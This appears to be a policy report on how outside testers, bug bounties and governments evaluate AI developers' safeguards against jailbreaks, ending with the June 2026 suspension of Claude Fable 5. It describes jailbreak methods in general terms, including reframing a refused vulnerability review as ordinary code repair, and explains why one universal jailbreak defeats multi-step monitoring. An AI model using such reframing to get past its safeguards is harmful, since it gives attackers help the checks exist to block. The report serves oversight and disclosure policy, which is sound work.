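These jailbreaks matter particularly because OpenAI relies on serious cyberattacks taking many steps. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its monitoring system caught 80.6 per cent of the dangerous cyber content. If the monitor had that chance of catching each step of a five-step attack, independently of the others, the chance of all five getting through would be 0.194^5, or about one in 3,600. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are not independent, because a method that gets past the monitor once will probably do so again. If it works every time, the extra steps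 add no protection. OpenAI gives a similar reason for concentrating on universal jailbreaks. It argues that an attack would become exponentially harder if the attacker needed a new jailbreak at every turn.

FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol was much more favourable, with none of its 1,500 jailbreaks working reliably. The two findings are compatible, because FAR.AI's attacks were static, while AISI's testers could adapt theirs, had inside information, and were attacking versions that OpenAI was still repairing. But an overseer who saw only FAR.AI's leaderboard would have had no reason to suspect that experts had been breaking the safeguards within hours.

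### Testing with the safeguards on and off

Testing a model with its safeguards off measures what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, while testing with them on measures how hard they are to defeat. OpenAI gave AISI two versions of GPT-5.5 for this purpose, one representing the model it planned to launch and one that refused fewer cybersecurity requests. AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also received both. CAISI's experts mainly used the launch version and switched to the other when it refused a request.

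Suppose testers attack two models with their safeguards on, and each completes 2 per cent of the attack tasks. The models look equally safe. With the safeguards off, the first completes 80 per cent of the tasks and the second 5 per cent. If somebody later finds a jailbreak that gets past all the safeguards, the first model becomes a serious danger and the second barely changes. The first model's developer should therefore have to provide much stronger evidence that its safeguards will hold.

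Testing only with the safeguards off can mislead too. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (FAR.AI, 2025) compared four older models. Two of them, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, showed similar knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry, both scoring 70 to 75 per cent on questions about it. But when the researchers rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent.

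The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions mild enough not to set off the filters. Such questions can't show how well a model would help with the actual steps of making a weapon. The researchers recommend giving government institutes access to models without safeguards, under strict security. The security is essential because anyone who stole a copy wouldn't need a jailbreak.

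It also helps to know whether a jailbreak makes the model worse at the task. A disguised request can be harder for the model to follow, so an attacker may get an answer that is useless. OpenAI checked this for the best jailbreak from its automated search, using CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software vulnerabilities:

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Success rate |
|---|---|
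| Without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak and no blocking | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak and the initial safeguards | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak and the strengthened safeguards | 0% |

The jailbreak hardly affected the model's skill, so the fall from 83 to 10 per cent was almost entirely due to the safeguards. The final 0 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards with this attack in mind. AISI's jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's abilities intact on public hacking benchmarks, but OpenAI does not publish the jailbreaks' success rates.

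AISI's capability tests give some idea of what an attacker could have done with these jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once it had initial access and instructions to attack, but cautioned that real networks are larger and more complex than its simulations. A jailbreak that preserves this ability is more worrying than one that works on a weaker model, even if both took six hours to find.

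Anthropic tested the model behind Fable 5 in a similar way, on a benchmark that breaks the writing of a browser exploit into 16 stages. With safeguards off, the model reached more than ten stages on average. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, none of which involved a jailbreak, but only after an average of 27 turns. An overseer should still ask how far the model had got before the safeguards flagged an attempt, because an attacker could keep any work the model had finished by then.

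### AISI's and CAISI's tests of Fable 5

Anthropic gave AISI the final launch version of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the model's system card quotes AISI's findings. Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single messages about topics such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days of work, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model.

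AISI's own jailbreak got answers to single messages, but none of the 30 published jailbreaks that another outside partner tried did. Resistance to well-known jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence about what a skilled tester can do, even on the easiest kind of request.

Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. This is consistent with AISI's findings under Anthropic's definition, which requires a universal jailbreak to unblock most or all cyber tasks. AISI did not call its jailbreak universal, but someone worried mainly about answers to single questions might have used the word for a jailbreak that worked on a range of such questions.

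AISI warns against comparing its results for Fable 5 with those for OpenAI's models. It got GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to carry out long tasks but couldn't reliably do so with Fable 5. That doesn't show that Fable 5 was better defended, because AISI had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks in which the model acts by itself. The test also can't settle whether Anthropic was right to expect the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, because AISI had only two or three days before the release and was still making progress at the end.

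CAISI's verdict sounds far more favourable. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 in June 2026, and it reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after this change and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI, which is part of the US Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is well placed to judge. NIST says it has completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some unreleased. Anthropic would also have been taking a considerable risk if it had misrepresented a government agency in the post announcing that the government had lifted its restrictions on the model.

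Still, an overseer can learn little from the words "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't say how long CAISI tested, what its researchers tried, whether they found any jailbreaks or which other safeguards they used for comparison. A determined expert could break safeguards within a week even if they were far stronger than any competitor's. AISI's statement is less flattering but more useful, because it describes what the testers achieved, how long it took and why the result might mislead. An overseer who wants to rely on CAISI's opinion should ask the agency for a similar account.

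### How far testers depend on developers

Nobody can test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers, and NIST says the two sides have renegotiated some of these. Unless the law requires an audit, a developer can decline to take part or leave a tester out. AISI did not take part in testing Mythos 5.1 before its release, which shows that even an established tester can't count on access to the next model.

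Developers also decide how much testers can see. AISI could read the full reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol in its tests for sabotage, but not that of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4. This gave AISI more evidence about Sol, but made comparisons with the earlier models less reliable where they depended on the reasoning. A developer could use this control to hide a decline in safety from one model to the next, though nothing suggests that OpenAI did so here.

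Testers can also depend on developers for money. Anthropic describes the firms that received its hacking tasks as vendors, and it pays some red-teamers by the hour. A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason not to embarrass its client. OpenAI argues that long relationships lead to better tests because returning testers already know its systems and improve their attacks over time. Trajectory Labs' successful reuse of an older jailbreak supports this argument. But a firm that has worked with one developer for years may also have adopted that developer's ideas about which failures matter. A sensible compromise would be to use some testers who know the system well and some who have never seen it.

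Government institutes don't need contracts from developers, but they may come to rely on developers' help. Anthropic has promised US government testers earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside them, and significant computing power. It has also promised to share new safeguards for independent government testing. This help would allow more thorough testing and directly address the problem AISI had with the GPT-5.5 repair, but it would also give the testers more to lose from a falling-out with Anthropic. An institute with its own computing budget could be blunter about what it finds.

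Developers have a legitimate reason to restrict what testers publish, since a full description of a jailbreak would help attackers. OpenAI leaves such details out of the public summary of its safeguards report. But that risk justifies withholding only the prompts and some details of the design. Publishing the version tested, the hours spent, the kind of access and the number of successes would help attackers very little. Withholding this information as well mainly protects developers from criticism.

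OpenAI published AISI's findings against both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in its own system cards, and Anthropic published AISI's statement about Fable 5, including the unfavourable parts. If testers depended completely on developers, they probably would not have produced such results, or we would not have heard about them. This evidence is limited because we can't count the results that developers persuaded testers to soften or drop. If developers agreed before testing began that testers could publish their findings, outsiders would have more reason to believe that a favourable result is complete.

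People without any special access can at least check a developer's documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. A review like this can reveal claims by a developer that nobody outside could confirm, but it can't find a jailbreak.

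### What carries over to newer models

AISI and CAISI tested Fable 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic has since replaced the model twice. Anthropic reports using the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5, so the earlier tests of those safeguards may still be informative, though less so if the new model responds differently to the same attacks. Anthropic also cites external testing of Fable 5.1 by METR, but to support its view that the model does not greatly speed up AI research. When a system card mentions external testing, overseers should therefore check whether the testers tried to break the safeguards or measured something else.

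Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on November 9, shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, which vetted organisations can already use, so tests with and without most of the protections should be relatively easy to arrange. Gray Swan's success rates from November provide some evidence about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon from outside the two companies. But those rates measure how often a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons, and an attacker planning a long cyberattack would care much more about whether one jailbreak keeps working throughout.

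## Bug bounties and the disclosure of jailbreaks

Developers choose which testers to hire, but the person with the best idea for an attack may be a student or hobbyist they have never heard of. Bug bounties can reach such people by offering money for a working jailbreak. The terms of a bounty affect who takes part, what they look for and how much the public learns, so overseers need to know them before drawing conclusions from the result.

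### From application to payment

OpenAI (2026) made its bounty for biological jailbreaks permanent in July 2026, starting with GPT-5.6. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The reward for a universal jailbreak is $50,000, double the previous amount, and OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial successes.

The permanent programme uses a predefined challenge. For the previous model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* required a single prompt that would get all five of the company's biosafety questions answered from a clean chat, without triggering moderation. A jailbreak that works on 80 per cent of dangerous biology requests has a 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, chance of working on all five questions at the first try. FAR.AI would call that jailbreak universal, since its threshold is 75 per cent, but the jailbreak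 would fail OpenAI's test about two times in three. Entrants have better odds if they can try again or adjust the prompt to the five questions.

A prompt that gets all five answers but sets off moderation also fails. That makes sense if OpenAI would ban the account before the attacker got much further, but not if the five answers were already enough to do harm.

Anthropic runs its biology bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted participants sign an NDA and receive a set of harmful biology questions. They also get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with its current classifiers. This lets them attack the system customers use, which most of Anthropic's outside testers for Fable 5 could not do. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed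 and accurate the model's answers are. It grades the answers with an internal rubric and at its sole discretion.

After Fable 5 returned to sale, Anthropic opened another programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of that model. It pays nothing, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it much more transparent than usual.

| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
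| Who may enter | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| What counts as success | One prompt that gets five answers from a clean chat without triggering moderation (GPT-5.5 terms) | A new jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a range of set questions | No fixed test; researchers submit potential jailbreaks for review |
| Who grades | OpenAI | Anthropic, with an unpublished rubric | Anthropic, which has published a draft severity scale |
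| Top payment | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| What finders may publish | Nothing about prompts, answers or findings (GPT-5.5 terms) | No jailbreak, even a resolved one, without consent | Their findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than about biological ones because the US government's action against Fable 5 put it under pressure, not because the risk is smaller. The timing supports their view. But there is also a good reason to be more careful with biology, since nobody can patch the human body the way a company can patch its software after an attack method becomes public.

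A bounty is a good offer only for someone with reason to think they are exceptional. Testers of Anthropic's older classifiers put in roughly 1,500 hours for each universal jailbreak. At that rate, $35,000 comes to about $23 an hour and $50,000 to about $33, and most entrants get nothing. But the people who succeeded reported taking only 27 hours on average, which would be about $1,300 an hour at Anthropic's top payment of $35,000.

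*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a maximum payout for exceptional critical findings in conventional security that is more than three times the biology prize. People who can find both jailbreaks and conventional flaws may well choose to look for the conventional ones. Anthropic has acknowledged a more direct danger of low pay, which is that someone who finds a jailbreak may sell it on the black market if no legitimate buyer pays well.

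### Developers that exclude jailbreaks

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks as of August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either explicitly excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws or had no such programme. The programmes that excluded jailbreaks covered conventional problems such as theft of company data or access to other people's accounts.

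OpenAI and Anthropic also keep jailbreaks out of their general bounties. In May 2026, Anthropic excluded them from its public security bounty and gave an email address for reporting them instead. OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for abuse risks that are not ordinary security flaws. But ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that jailbreaks are out of scope there too, although OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy. Some filter of this kind is sensible, because staff would otherwise spend too much time on reports of trivial problems, such as a chatbot being rude.

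Google makes a more principled objection, that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also tried Google's two tools, a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither had a place to describe how the jailbreak works, and the form said that action was not guaranteed.

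Google may be right that no quick repair will make a model resistant to jailbreaks in general. But a developer that needs months to fix a weakness has more reason to hear about it early, and in the meantime it can watch for attempts to use the jailbreak.

SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting problems with its models. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from responding, because a record that they knew of a danger could later help victims prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that this was SpaceXAI's reason. But the incentive exists, and courts or regulators could weaken it by treating developers who ignore a report at least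 as severely as those who acknowledge one.

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offered a public form for reporting biological jailbreaks, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they write that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report them. However, Anthropic did not commit on that page to replying or to letting the researcher publish later. Under its security bounty, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue researchers who follow the rules in good faith. But researchers who report jailbreaks can't be sure that these promises cover them, because jailbreaks are outside that bounty's scope and trying to obtain harmful answers may break Anthropic's usage policy.

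An overseer can't rely on general safety grades to judge how well a developer handles reports. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, gave Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic the same C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026, even though Google, unlike the other two, had no programme for jailbreaks.

### When nobody wins the bounty

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests that low payouts from OpenAI's general safety bounty could mean that the safeguards are already strong, that too few people have looked, or that the company defines success narrowly to save money. The author thinks the first is most likely, but notes that outsiders can't check because OpenAI doesn't reveal which reports it rejected or why.

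The same problem affects a biology bounty that nobody wins. Suppose an overseer starts with a 50 per cent belief that a universal jailbreak exists, and that entrants would need 1,500 hours on average to find it. If 50 people each spend ten hours looking, they have about a 28 per cent chance of finding it. The overseer also thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rules are so strict that graders would reject this jailbreak whoever submitted it. If the jailbreak exists, the chance of a winner is then 0.28 × 0.7, or about 20 per cent. When nobody wins, the overseer's belief that it exists should fall only from 50 to 44 per cent.

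More work helps less than one might expect:

| Hours of testing with no winner | Belief that a jailbreak exists, if the rules would certainly accept it | Belief, with a 30% chance that the rules would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 42% | 44% |
| 6,000 | 2% | 24% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 23% |

However long people search for jailbreaks, the result is less reassuring if readers doubt how the reports were graded. A developer can reduce much of this doubt by publishing its grading rules and the number of reports that came close, which takes far less work than another 6,000 hours of testing.

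The size of the reward mostly affects how many hours people put in. The top payment in Anthropic's bounties was $15,000 in 2024, $25,000 in 2025 and $35,000 by May 2026. The company may have raised it because stronger safeguards take longer to break, but it may also have wanted more entrants. Overseers should therefore ask how many participants were active, how many hours they spent and which model they attacked. Anthropic published the number of hours for the cyber bounty before Fable 5's launch, but the testers had spent those hours on a weaker stand-in.

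Short bounties favour people who already have an attack. In May 2025, Anthropic invited researchers to attack classifiers it had not yet deployed, in a programme that ended on May 18. OpenAI gave people much longer with GPT-5.5, opening applications on April 23, 2026 and ending tests on July 27. Even that may be too short for someone who joined late and had to invent a new method.

Both companies' permanent paid bounties for universal jailbreaks cover biology, which is often the area they defend best. AISI jailbroke one model far faster for other harmful requests than for biological ones, so an unclaimed biology bounty is no evidence that the same model would resist requests about explosives or fraud.

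### What confidentiality agreements hide

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a developer may need to keep a jailbreak secret until it has a fix. They object that the agreements cover much more than the dangerous details and never expire.

Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may say that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, the test questions, details of the classifiers or which models they tested. Anthropic may use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely. Participants are the people best placed to correct Anthropic's summary of the results, but these terms prevent them from doing so without permission.

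Suppose an entrant in a bounty like OpenAI's gets the model to answer four of the five questions. The company decides not to pay and later announces, truthfully, that nobody found a universal jailbreak. A minister reading the announcement wouldn't learn that someone had come within one question of the prize, and a nondisclosure agreement would prevent the entrant from publishing the result or publicly disputing the grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these agreements also prevent people from telling governments about a jailbreak.

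Other developers may not hear about a jailbreak either. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, but the NDAs do not clearly allow someone who has reported one to OpenAI to warn Google. Anthropic, by contrast, promises in its security bounty never to restrict participants from reporting similar flaws to other organisations.

Secrecy can also keep skilled people away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, many commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to the NDA, and one who was interested in this kind of testing called signing it "a lot to ask". We can't tell from forum comments how many experts stayed away, but OpenAI could publish how many of the people it accepted signed the NDA and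 took part.

Anthropic allows other companies far less secrecy about their flaws. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on November 16, cut the time it waits before disclosing software flaws from 90 days to 30 for serious ones and 45 for the rest. Jailbreaks may need longer, because a developer that blocks one wording may leave close variants working. That would justify a longer deadline for some details, but hardly justifies having no deadline for anything, including the fact that a jailbreak existed and how long the repair took.

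### Claims made in public

People who don't want to sign an NDA often publish their findings on social media instead. An overseer then faces a dramatic claim, usually with screenshots, and a denial from a company that wants to protect its product.

In June 2026, a hacker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that he posted screenshots as evidence that he had obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said was the model's system prompt. Anthropic replied that he had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious risks. It also said that a wider review of recent usage had found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards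 to produce genuinely dangerous content.

The two sides may define "jailbreak" differently. If the model refused to explain something and the hacker then got the explanation, he got past its refusal training, which is a safeguard. Anthropic counts only attacks that defeat its core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Its definition is more useful for deciding whether to withdraw a model.

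Screenshots of Fable 5 conversations can't establish that Fable 5 wrote the answers, because it passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This may be what Anthropic meant when it said that some of the answers were not Fable 5's. But a dangerous answer from Opus would still be a failure of the product, so the content of the answer matters more than which model wrote it. Anthropic judged the content harmless, and SecurityWeek did not report any independent check of that judgment.

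0DIN, a bounty firm that sells a scanner for finding such weaknesses, found that 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5. It calls 11 a minimum because it had to stop testing when Anthropic suspended the model. But its post doesn't say what help those jailbreaks obtained, and an overseer would need that detail to use the count. Another outside tester found that none of 30 published jailbreaks worked on single harmful requests. Both results can be right if 0DIN used milder requests or counted less complete answers. 0DIN also wrongly blamed Pliny's post for the government's order to suspend the model, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave trace to an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks.

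In July 2026, a researcher announced a universal jailbreak that worked on models from several developers. The researcher withheld the prompt, which kept it away from criminals but also prevented readers from repeating the test. An expert from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed a sample of the biology answers from Gemini and Grok, and judged that some instructions were incomplete or scientifically flawed but that the models had given extensive, actionable detail on high-risk subjects. The review supports the claim that the answers were dangerous, but it can't establish how reliably the jailbreak worked. FAR.AI separately discovered many universal jailbreaks for the same two developers' models, which makes the researcher's claim easier to believe. The researcher found it extremely difficult to warn all the affected companies, because some had no reporting channel and others imposed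 overlapping restrictions.

A more recent dispute is about whether Anthropic fixed a jailbreak. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that a researcher and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT team described seven jailbreaks in July, two of which worked on Claude. Various models gave answers ranging from recipes for petrol bombs to advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. Anthropic marked the reports of the two Claude jailbreaks as "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market launch in November, the researcher tried one of them again with the same prompts. He says that it still worked and that Anthropic did not answer his messages.

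Nobody has independently confirmed his account. It would be embarrassing if true, since a jailbreak also called Inception had been public since April 2025. No organisation currently has the job of checking it, though anyone trusted with the original prompts could easily do so by sending them to Claude again and having the answers graded.

### Proposals for a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to start with changes they can make alone. NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers about the jailbreak. Developers would accept reports all year on a wide range of harms and publish their grading rules in enough detail for an expert to apply them. If a researcher disputed a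 grade, an independent expert could review it. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

Both authors have a personal stake in the subject. Barton-Cooper has had his own report ignored, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and publishes jailbreak research. But the case doesn't depend on them alone, because CNAS, SecureBio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have made overlapping proposals.

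Published grading rules might encourage people to satisfy the rules without finding anything dangerous. This happened in Anthropic's 2024 trial, where the best-scoring reports mostly exploited the automatic grader. Developers could reduce the problem by publishing the criteria and keeping the test questions secret. Year-round channels also require someone to read every report. Anthropic already reserves the right to dismiss false or purely theoretical security reports written by AI, and an open channel for jailbreaks would probably attract many more such reports.

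Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house as a longer-term measure. A researcher would send it a jailbreak, and its staff would verify the researcher's identity and grade the jailbreak with the help of outside specialists. The clearing house would then warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a deadline for repairs. Afterwards the researcher could publish the work and be paid from a fund financed by the developers. The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how severe they were and how long each repair took.

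The model for this is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. When a flaw affects several companies, CERT/CC coordinates the repairs and publishes an advisory, so no single company can suppress the finding indefinitely. It has already handled jailbreaks on a small scale. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described two jailbreaks, one of them called Inception, that affected several AI services.

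The most serious objection is that a clearing house could spread working jailbreaks. It would hold the most dangerous ones in one place, and criminals and foreign intelligence services would have strong reasons to steal them. Every warning would also expose the jailbreak to more people. If five developers received it and careless staff at one leaked it, the other four would suffer. Under the present system, a jailbreak may stay with one researcher and one company, which is bad for the other companies but limits how many people could leak it.

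A clearing house could limit this danger by giving each developer only what it needs to reproduce the problem on its own model, and by storing the harmful answers separately from the prompts. Some danger would remain, so the clearing house should probably begin with cyber jailbreaks of moderate severity and add biological ones only after its security has withstood testing.

Deadlines are also harder to set for jailbreaks than for software flaws. A software company can usually issue a patch, and publication then does limited harm to customers who install it. With jailbreaks, one developer may finish its fix in a week while another has hardly started, and nobody can fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Even a general description might help a skilled attacker if a related method still works. The clearing house would need the power to extend a deadline and a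 duty to announce each extension publicly. Otherwise, repeated extensions could let developers return to indefinite secrecy.

The number of reported jailbreaks could mislead overseers who are comparing developers. A developer that pays well and answers promptly will receive more reports than one that ignores them, so its models may look worse even if they are safer. The time taken to repair a jailbreak of a given severity would be a fairer measure.

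In July 2026, a group from six American universities, including MIT and Carnegie Mellon, released FLARE-AI, open-source software that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is at an early stage and depends on developers' willingness to engage. Researchers can now at least create a record outside the company that it received a warning. But FLARE-AI can't make a developer reply or repair anything, so governments that buy AI models could make a working response to such reports a condition of the contract.

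## What one exploit showed in the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market because of one reported jailbreak. Officials decided in about a day, based on a report that very few people had read. What the jailbreak had obtained became clearer only afterwards, and the two sides still describe it differently.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 alongside Mythos 5, the less restricted version for vetted organisations. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and the government had not objected.

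Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way past part of its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him. A source in POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) says instead that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios, but what they reported isn't public.

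Bessent and other senior officials met on the morning of June 12 and spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that afternoon. A senior White House official told POLITICO that the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic denied any begging and said the company got 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an order to keep both models from foreign nationals. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. The administration seems to have intended this. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), when Amodei realised the models would have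 to go offline, he called the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, but WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026) reports that talks on June 15 ended with the controls still in place. A US official told Axios that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and the National Security Agency (NSA) then rejected Anthropic's first changes to the safeguards as inadequate. On June 27, Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that some agencies had judged the model safe to return, while the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved it. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale on July 1.

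### Who had read the report

Amazon's researchers had written the report. Anthropic had read a report that it believed was the basis of the order. It said on June 12 that the government itself had given it only verbal evidence.

It is less clear who in the government had read the report. Axios reports that Amazon called officials to share it. A White House official told POLITICO that Amazon's findings were "run past" the NSA and that officials felt they had "proof". WIRED's sources say the NSA helped review the vulnerabilities and replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away. So somebody at the NSA had probably seen the report or a detailed summary. Nothing published establishes that Bessent, Lutnick or President Trump, who reportedly approved the decision, had read it.

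In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave the most direct public answer about the basis for the order. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a congressional committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that this was CAISI's function. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The government may well have run good tests, but it has not published any results, and it had only about a day between Jassy's call and the order.

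The only identified reader of the report outside the government and the two companies is Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty expert who founded Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it. However, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a television segment by Sy and Hudgins, a Wall Street Journal reporter referred to "a lot of" experts who had seen the report and thought the government had overreacted. He may have been thinking of the dozens of security professionals who signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris, who also signed it, says her colleagues had not yet read the report.

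### What the researchers demonstrated

According to Moussouris, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and a Claude Opus model open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the work as ordinary repair. A programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it, so the repaired file also shows where the flaw was. The researchers then turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs, a process Moussouris calls multistep and manual.

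Anthropic later gave a less flattering description, saying that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited. The two descriptions may refer to the same thing, since a common way to test a repair is to try the attack and check that it now fails. But Anthropic's statement on the day of the order mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", not the exploit code. Although the company wrote that statement within hours, someone who relied on it would have thought the finding milder than it was.

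The choice of code also limits what the report can show. Known vulnerabilities may have appeared in the model's training data, which would make them easier to find. Planted flaws avoid that problem but may be simpler than the ones that survive for years in widely used software. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

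### The competing accounts

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the administration's case in public. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is clearly serious. Anthropic had itself described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards in Fable 5 made the same model fit to sell. A gap in them therefore deserved urgent attention until someone had measured how serious it was. But Sacks's argument assumes that the jailbreak gave people enough access to the model's capabilities to use it as a cyberweapon, which was the point in dispute.

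Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that other models freely gave the help it obtained, and that such a finding should not cause a recall. A source close to Anthropic told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that the company had not refused to resolve the issue. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had first responded that this was "not a real issue".

Amazon declined to describe its conversations with the government. When Fable 5 returned, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, published *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. In it, AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, wrote that Amazon's testers had helped improve the safeguards, and that the most important purpose of such safeguards was to keep adversaries from "deep vulnerability research". She did not say whether the original jailbreak had allowed any such research. Amazon owns part of Anthropic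 and sells access to Fable 5, so it had money at stake whichever way it judged the finding, which makes its silence on this point hard to interpret.

Moussouris thinks there was no bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. But by the definition used here, it was a narrow jailbreak, because Fable 5 refused a request, the researchers rephrased it, and they got help that the safeguards had been set to block. Her more important claim is that the help was harmless. She is well qualified to judge that, having helped to renegotiate international export controls on hacking software, but Anthropic chose her as its reviewer and other experts could not check her assessment.

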